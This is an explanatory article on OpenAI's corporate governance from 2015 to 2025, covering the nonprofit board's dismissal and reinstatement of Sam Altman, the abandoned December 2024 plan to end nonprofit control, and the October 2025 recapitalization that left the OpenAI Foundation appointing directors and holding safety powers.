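# OpenAI's 2024–2025 restructuring and the power left to its nonprofit

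## What the nonprofit controlled, and what happened in November 2023

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and is still controlled by one. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in Delaware to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for the benefit of humanity. Since 2019 OpenAI has run its business through a for-profit subsidiary that can take investors' money. The nonprofit's board had the legal right to run that subsidiary, and in November 2023 it used this right to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned five days later, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

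In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, in which the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. Many people had concluded after November 2023 that the nonprofit had no real power. How much power the right to appoint directors gives it depends partly on what powers the board had in 2023 and why it lost.

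### The structure from 2015 to 2024

Shareholders own an ordinary company, elect its directors and can sue them. A charity has no owners. Its directors owe it a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, which binds them to the charity's mission. As *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out, OpenAI's directors also chose their own successors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out.

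Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, former employees and nonprofit groups, reports that donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million. OpenAI's leaders wanted billions, mostly for computing power, so in March 2019 they set up what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of the money they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so a stake of $1 million could pay out at most $100 million. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

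Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their financial stake. In the paperwork, the company advised investors to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

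OpenAI separated control from ownership. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a small entity that controlled the for-profit. Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and came to hold 49% of the operating company, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

The board also had a claim on the technology OpenAI hoped to build eventually. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the Charter's definition, means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, according to *Non-profit motives*, an *Economist* article.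 On paper, then, a handful of directors without shares could one day have taken the company's most valuable product out of its largest investor's reach. (The October 2025 recapitalization removed the profit caps and gave Microsoft rights beyond AGI.)

Much of the evidence on how this worked in practice comes from a spring 2026 trial in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, and Musk plans to appeal. The witnesses had reputations to protect, but they testified under oath, and several had kept documents.

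Their testimony points to a weakness that existed before the dismissal. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, said the founders had built the structure to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed managers who kept the board informed. Piedmont Exedra, a Bay Area news site, reported that by 2023 she doubted the directors could trust what the chief executive told them. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and another director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). A board that learns of its company's main product this way keeps its legal powers but has little chance of using them in time.

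Microsoft had influence over OpenAI despite having no board seat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that its contracts gave it a part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialized its technology, and the right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman Day 9*, 2026).

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The outside members were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. These three needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it.

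At other directors' request, Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to accounts collected in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. In testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner attributed Altman's removal to "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board.

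The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November. They told Altman in a video call the next day and published a statement saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Murati became interim chief executive. The directors had also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

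Over the weekend, Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because his dismissal put in doubt a purchase of their shares that Thrive was about to lead, which reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That is a defensible reading of the law for a charity's director.

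On 19 November the directors stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, which also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied in court having demanded Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

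The offer made the staff's threat credible. On 20 November, about 700 of 770 employees by Fried and Reiter's count (Field gives more than 750) signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later told the jury that he had feared for OpenAI's survival. He called switching sides "a Hail Mary". The remaining directors still seemed ready to lose the staff. Murati had texted Altman during the night that they "don't care if everyone quits".

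The board agreed to Altman's return on 22 November. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a cross-examination in which Musk's lawyer said Altman's conditions for returning included the removal of the old board and a say in choosing the new one, with Nadella's approval. Altman got most of this. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, who now chairs the Foundation, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined it. Microsoft received the right to send an observer. But D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed, and Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024.

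### Two versions of the lesson

People have drawn two lessons from those five days, and the stronger is that the board had no real power at all. The best argument for it is that the nonprofit controlled little of what made the company valuable. The nonprofit's employees had moved to the company in 2019. The company's value lay in a few hundred people who could change employer over a weekend, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft also held a licence to the existing technology, so staff who went there could have resumed much of their work. On this view, the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power, because the staff can leave with him.

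Several legal scholars take roughly this view of mission-driven boards. Fried and Reiter disagree with it but quote two examples. Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic", and a *Harvard Law Review* note describes employees paid in equity as "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about the mission. Altman came close to the same view on a 2024 podcast, which Musk's lawyer played to the jury. He said that the board had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

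When OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him, Altman added that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. This is accurate, and it is the basis for the weaker lesson that the board had formal control but not effective control. Formal control means the powers a legal document gives the nonprofit, such as appointing and removing directors. Effective control is the ability to use those powers against the wishes of management, staff or investors and make the decision last.

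The events fit the weaker lesson better. Four directors removed the chief executive, effective that day, without consulting Microsoft or any other investor. Two days later they installed another chief executive over the objections of senior managers. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders had enough votes to hold out, but they had no way to keep staff and capital from leaving.

Fried and Reiter argue that the directors came close to wiping out the investors, a risk that directors answerable to those investors would probably never have taken. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the board was powerless. They also judge that dismissing Altman defeated its own purpose, since he ended up staying while Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded, left the following year. It is plausible that the dismissal caused those departures, but Fried and Reiter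 do not establish that it did.

A reply to both versions is that the directors lost because they prepared badly, and considerable evidence supports it. Toner conceded that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Altman testified that he had warned the directors during the call that a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in the same live blog). The directors never gave the staff a full explanation. Shear, whom they had chosen themselves, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing (*DeepLearning.AI* newsletter, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*).

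Most importantly, the board had not secured Murati's support. She had supplied some of the evidence but did not tell her staff that she had. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to legitimize the decision and did not see that her own support would have done this. Toner said Murati held back until she knew where the wind was blowing and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but Murati's text messages from that weekend, in which she hoped that Nadella could "help undo this", confirm that she did not support the board.

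If better preparation could have saved the decision, the board had power it could use, and the strong lesson is wrong. It is less certain how much preparation would have changed. A reasoned public statement, backed by Murati, might have split the staff and given the directors some more weeks. It would not have removed the employees' financial interest in the company or Microsoft's offer. It is also unclear whether Murati would have been an ally. She testified that her complaints were "completely management related". *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that she said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. Poor preparation probably explains some of the speed of the collapse, but any board would still have faced the problem that people and money could easily leave.

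### Who can act when the board does not

Besides the directors, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had legal power over OpenAI's mission, because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation with its assets and main operations in California. Shareholders who think directors are betraying a company can sue them, but the public has no general right to sue on a charity's behalf, even though the beneficiary of OpenAI's charity is humanity at large. State law gives that task to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can make a charity's directors serve its purpose and protect its assets, a power called charity oversight.

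In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the leading Delaware case, the state's supreme court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that plainly threatens the purpose or the assets is outside the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal interest in it approve. The duty is owed to the purpose and the directors cannot waive it, so an attorney general can step in when a board has done nothing or has itself agreed to the harmful step. In California, a statute gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that they follow their founding documents.

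*Not for Private Gain* set out this law for the two attorneys general in April 2025. Its signatories were campaigning against OpenAI's plan, but Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* agrees on the basic point that either official could have blocked the restructuring.

An attorney general can object to a transaction, set conditions or sue, but cannot run an AI laboratory from day to day, and must first decide to look into it. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, warned that the company might come to put profit before the charitable purpose, and thought it "imperative that some government authority remain alert". Still, the threat that researchers would move to Microsoft, which defeated the board, has less force against the attorneys general in both states, who answer to voters and would keep their powers even if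 the researchers left.

The restructuring tested the nonprofit's control differently from Altman's dismissal. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, and others reversed the decision by threatening to leave. To end nonprofit control while keeping the company, management and investors needed the nonprofit's consent, and they needed two attorneys general not to block the plan. The board that would have to consent was formed after Altman's return, and he had rejoined it in March 2024. The plan of December 2024 could therefore show whether formal control survives when management and investors want to end it and, if it does, whether the directors or the attorneys general defend it.

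## The December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control and its reversal in May 2025

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published its nonprofit board's plan for the nonprofit to stop running the business.

### The plan and the money that depended on it

OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would exchange its claim on the company's profits for some of them, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also lose control of the company, which OpenAI mentioned in half a sentence near the end of the post. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields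 such as health care, education and science.

The main reason for the December plan was money. OpenAI wrote that investors required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" to provide funding at the scale it now needed. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". OpenAI had designed that structure in 2019 to have roughly this effect.

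In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on protection in case it failed to simplify its capital structure. If it failed, they would be released from some funding commitments or could take their money back with interest.

On 31 March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion to follow in April and the rest in December (*Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). The December payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed a recapitalization by the end of 2025 (or early 2026 in some circumstances), but only $10 billion if it did not.

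But the condition covered only a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning new rules for dividing the company's profits. Under SoftBank's published terms, OpenAI could leave the nonprofit in control and still collect the full amount. Investors may have privately wanted more, but the case for ending nonprofit control was weaker than the case for replacing the profit caps, and OpenAI's December post did not separate the two.

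By April 2025 the board had ten members. Besides Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers, they included Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency. Another director, Fidji Simo, left the board that spring to become a senior OpenAI executive.

### The attorneys general, Musk's lawsuit and his bid

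Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan before OpenAI had published anything about it. She opened the review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported in early January that Jennings had disclosed the review in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit.

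Musk had filed that lawsuit in August 2024, and in November he asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until trial. On 10 February 2025, before the judge ruled, his lawyer sent the board an offer from a group of investors, including Musk's AI company, xAI, to buy all of the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion.

OpenAI called the bid a sham, pointing out that the letter contained no evidence of financing and that one backer had said on television that the purpose was to get information about OpenAI. The board nevertheless commissioned legal and financial analyses, then unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. The board had real formal control, because nobody could buy the nonprofit's assets without the directors' agreement, but the rejection is poor evidence of effective control, since Altman and his managers wanted the same outcome. The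 bid also put a public figure on the nonprofit's assets just when OpenAI was preparing to value the nonprofit's stake.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction on 4 March in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk's challenge to the restructuring depended on whether his donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for. He had emails but no signed agreement, and the judge called his chances of proving a trust "a toss-up", which was too weak for an injunction. She also observed that his offer to buy the assets undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

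Much of the rest of her reasoning went against OpenAI. She wrote that if a trust existed, the public interest and the balance of fairness would favour stopping a breach of it. She accepted for the purposes of the motion that Musk could sue as a donor, and offered a trial on this claim in the autumn of 2025. Joseph Grundfest, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), read the order as a finding that there "might well be a serious flaw" in the plan.

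Musk also asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let Musk sue with the attorney general's permission. Bonta refused in April, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Bonta's office kept its own review open.

### The petition and the open letter

Most of the other opponents could not sue, so they wrote to the officials who could. On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The petitioners took Altman's return in November 2023 as proof that the board could not protect charitable assets.

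They followed a precedent from the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations with the full value of the charity's assets. They asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, determine the value of the nonprofit's assets and transfer those assets to nonprofits with independent boards. By this reasoning, leaving the existing nonprofit in control would have solved little.

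Former OpenAI employees disagreed in a brief they tried to file in Musk's case the same month, calling nonprofit control "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and a "fundamental safeguard" of its mission. The judge declined to accept the brief, saying it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues.

The fullest case for keeping nonprofit control came in the letter of 17 April from Not for Private Gain. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed first. More than 30 people and organizations joined him:

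- legal scholars, among them Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, Anu Bradford and Katharina Pistor of Columbia, and Michael Dorff of UCLA;
- the economists Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Luigi Zingales, the first two of them Nobel laureates;
- the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell;
- nine more former OpenAI employees, including Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo;
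- advocacy groups, or people from them, including Encode AI, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Center for Humane Technology.

They began with the charity's purpose. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is only one means to that. The Charter even promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. So, they argued, OpenAI had to show that a restructuring served the charity's purpose, not just that it would make OpenAI more competitive.

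The signatories then listed what the plan would remove. The attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's directors to the charitable purpose, but only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for wrongly balancing profit and public benefit. The signatories expected those shareholders to push for profit. The table gives their assessment of six safeguards, alongside the assessment several of them made of the revised plan in May.

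| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
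| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Promise to stop competing and assist another project | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

("By default" means under ordinary Delaware law, unless OpenAI added terms of its own.)

OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced charities in history. The signatories replied that no price could compensate for the loss of control, because the nonprofit could not buy similar influence over AGI elsewhere. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate company, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. OpenAI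 was not offering a premium. It had put no value on control, and the nonprofit would receive shares in return for its existing claim on profits.

This argument is legally strong but leaves a practical objection. If OpenAI could not raise enough capital, the nonprofit might end up controlling a company that no longer mattered, and the Charter itself states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective. The signatories replied that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its shares required ending nonprofit control, and SoftBank's terms support them on this point. They also argued that OpenAI winning the race would help humanity only if it were a better winner than its rivals, and that the nonprofit's duty to the public was the best reason to think it would be.

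They listed OpenAI's lapses to show that it had no other claim to be better. The lapses included rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power, and all of them had happened under nonprofit control. In a footnote, they conceded that a reader might take the list as evidence that the structure did not work, but answered that unenforced commitments should be enforced.

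They therefore asked the attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, to stop the restructuring and demand answers to 13 questions, including whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring. They wanted the attorneys general to then remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision and make sure that a majority of the board had no personal interest in the company. They also said the board needed its own staff and budget, and prompt information from management. Toner and McCauley had testified to the lack of such information in 2023.

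### The reversal and what it left open

OpenAI still defended its plan when the letter appeared. According to NBC DFW, a spokesperson said that the nonprofit would be "strengthened" and that the company would have a structure similar to those of competitors such as Anthropic and xAI. On 5 May, less than three weeks after the letter's date, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with both attorneys general.

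Most of the December plan survived. The company would still become a PBC with ordinary shares and no profit caps, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He called the change "not a sale". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, Taylor described the new arrangement as "extremely close" to the existing one, and Altman said investors were happy to continue funding OpenAI. If so, OpenAI could keep its financing without ending nonprofit control.

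Hedley, Dorff and three others disagreed with Taylor in a follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain the same month. They argued that the nonprofit would no longer manage the company directly and would mainly elect the PBC's directors, who would have a legal duty to balance profit against mission. If the nonprofit fired a board for putting profit first, the replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The attorneys general would also lose power, since their authority covers the nonprofit's directors but not how a PBC's board strikes that balance. The five asked for a clause in the PBC's founding document that would put the mission first, backed by an explicit power to fire directors and executives.

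OpenAI answered part of this on 15 May, in a 13-page letter to Bonta from its lawyers. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) promised the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them "at any time, for any reason". The nonprofit would also have to consent to any change of mission and any sale of the company. On the directors' duties the lawyers simply restated Delaware law, under which a PBC's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, of people the company affects and of the public. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, notes that no Delaware PBC has ever been held liable for neglecting its public mission. (The October 2025 terms dealt with some of these gaps.)

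The letter was formally a reply to the April petition. OpenAI's lawyers denied that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets. They said that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its stakes in the company, and that it had received fair value in 2019 for what it transferred. They rejected the charge that private profits put the nonprofit's tax exemption at risk, citing Mozilla, where a foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The petitioners had claimed that employees backed Altman in 2023 for the money, which the lawyers called "outrageous". The lawyers also quoted the former employees' brief, which supported Musk, to show the merits of nonprofit control.

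OpenAI's lawyers misleadingly listed among the petition's "misconceptions" the claim that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. When the petitioners wrote this on 9 April, OpenAI still planned for the PBC to "run and control" the business. It dropped that plan only ten days before its lawyers replied.

### Why OpenAI changed course

The best-supported explanation for the reversal is pressure from the attorneys general. Taylor and Altman both named the two offices, and the Delaware Department of Justice later wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides had a motive to give this account, since Jennings could claim a success and OpenAI still needed her not to object. Neither side has published what the officials demanded in the spring of 2025, but the explanation fits the officials' legal position and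 OpenAI's timetable. OpenAI had $20 billion depending on a recapitalization by about the end of the year, so a lawsuit from either state could have seriously damaged the company even if it eventually won. If this explanation is right, the attorneys general used their oversight of charities to preserve the nonprofit's control after its own directors had proposed to give it up.

Public opposition probably contributed to the reversal by giving Jennings and Bonta legal arguments and making it politically risky for them, as elected officials, to do nothing. The opposing groups had no vote on the transaction, and the main petitions asked an attorney general to act. ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash* (2025) attributes the reversal to public opposition in its title, and OpenAI's mention of "civic leaders" supports that explanation. The *List of petitions against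 OpenAI's for-profit move* includes groups as different as the consumer group Public Citizen and Meta, a direct competitor.

Musk's lawsuit was a more direct threat. The judge had offered a trial in the autumn, shortly before SoftBank's deadline, on whether the restructuring would break a charitable trust, and keeping the nonprofit in control made that claim harder to argue. If the lawsuit caused the reversal, the power to force it lay with a donor and a federal court. But OpenAI had just defeated the request for an injunction, and the reversal did not end the lawsuit, which OpenAI won after it went to trial in 2026. Litigation risk probably added to the pressure but is unlikely to have been decisive on its own.

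A last possibility is that OpenAI's leaders came to see nonprofit control as useful to themselves. Not for Private Gain noted a *Financial Times* report of 17 February, a week after Musk's bid, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Keeping the nonprofit in control also spared OpenAI from having to put a price on that control. In their May letter, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's $97.4 billion offer was irrelevant because control would not change hands. If so, management kept the nonprofit in charge because a friendly board protects it from outsiders, and the reversal would not be evidence that the board could overrule management. But OpenAI kept defending the December plan for more than two months after the bid, so takeover defence better explains why its leaders could accept the reversal than why it happened when it did.

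None of these explanations involves the nonprofit's directors resisting management. The follow-up letter gave the board more credit, describing the reversal as a sign that it was "open minded and responsive to external concerns". The directors did have to approve the change, and some may have pressed for it in private. In public, OpenAI had told the court on 9 April that halting a restructuring would impair the mission, and the board reversed itself on nonprofit control 26 days later.

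## The October 2025 recapitalization: what the nonprofit kept and what it gave up

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. Holders of capped-profit interests exchanged them for ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

The Foundation's powers rest on three documents. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day on largely the same conditions. The third is the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, which OpenAI filed in Delaware on 28 October. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won.

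### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N stock, a special class of shares separate from its financial stake. Under the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as the Foundation holds these shares, and it can also remove them. Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. This protects the Foundation's control from outsiders, but its own directors could still give it up, as they planned in December 2024 to do.

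While it holds the stock, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the mission or anything else in the public benefit article of its certificate;
- agree to a takeover or a sale of material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares with a vote on the election of directors;
- change its certificate or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm.

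These vetoes mostly protect the Foundation's other powers. None of them covers the choice of chief executive, the budget or the products.

The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them with other shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the certificate, the other shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* wrongly described the nonprofit's power to remove directors as sole too.

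Suppose every share carries one vote, all shares vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26%. Removal needs 66.7% of all votes, so about 90% of the other shareholders' 74% must vote in favour. Blocking it takes more than a third of the votes, so the Foundation would need allies with another 7.4%. If new share issues reduced its stake to 15%, the others would need only 78% of their shares. Even then they could not choose the replacement, because only the Foundation can appoint one.

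The Foundation's share of the votes may differ from its share of the equity. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* describes a 30-page certificate with several classes of stock, including preferred shares in several series. If some classes cannot vote on removals, the 90% figure changes. The California memorandum also lets the PBC issue Class B common stock for acquisitions without the Foundation's approval, an exception to the veto on new voting shares. This exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares could not vote on directors, so acquisitions could probably dilute the Foundation's ability to protect a director.

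The PBC's board now decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissal requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, reported in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The new rule makes dismissal harder, but it would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three nonemployee directors voted against him. If the PBC's board were divided, the Foundation could also replace some of its directors. That would take longer than the November 2023 video call on which Altman was dismissed, and would give investors and staff more time to respond.

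### Safety and security decisions

The Foundation kept its strongest powers over safety. A PBC's directors normally balance profit against the public benefit, but on "safety and security issues" OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule is in the public benefit article of the certificate of incorporation, so the PBC cannot change it without the Foundation's approval.

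The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The PBC and the Foundation also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. Kolter remained chair. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, along with any other information they get about safety. This partly addresses Toner and McCauley's complaint that the old board learned too little, but it does not help if management withholds information from the PBC's own directors.

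The 2025 agreements do not define "safety and security". The phrase might cover only catastrophic misuse such as cyberattacks, or it could extend to military contracts or a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 episode of 80,000 Hours' podcast, host Rob Wiblin said that if the committee itself decides what the words mean, "there's almost no limit" to the constraints it could put on releases. His guest Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain statements, thought the powers were substantial but worried about leaving the work to four volunteer directors without staff.

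OpenAI has not published the documents that would settle the question. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking for the language of the committee's contract and for a September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. The California memorandum quotes one line of that resolution, about overseeing "model development and deployment". The only drastic measure the memorandum names is halting a release, so it is unclear whether the committee could also stop a training run or the internal use of a model.

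The PBC also made a less noticed promise that could matter as much, to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about those needs, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the Foundation can therefore demand its own safety staff. The contract containing these terms is also unpublished.

### What the attorneys general can do

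The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. It must also notify California if either headquarters is to leave the state. The officials cannot veto these steps under the agreements, but they can use the notice period to study them and go to court. In California, the period starts only when the notice is complete, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The list does not explicitly include surrendering the Class N stock, though that would presumably count as a change of control.

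Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet them every quarter. Delaware secured similar meetings. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of PBCs. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's written consent, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over it.

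The attorneys general nevertheless oversee less of the business than when the nonprofit managed it directly. They now oversee how the Foundation uses its own powers and whether OpenAI complies with the agreements. Not For Private Gain suggested there might still be more oversight in practice, because the meetings and reports are compulsory. A missed report is also much easier to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty.

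On the day of the recapitalization, Altman said a stock market listing was "the most likely path" for the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The PBC cannot cancel the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent, even for a listing, but new investors may press for changes. In its 2026 update, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contract would survive.

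### What the nonprofit gave up

The outcome lies between the 2019 structure and the December 2024 plan.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Direct management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; vetoes; safety powers |
| Mission comes before profit | In everything | No | In safety and security decisions |
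| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | All profits above the caps | Shares, reportedly worth $30 billion | 26% of the shares ($130 billion) and a warrant |

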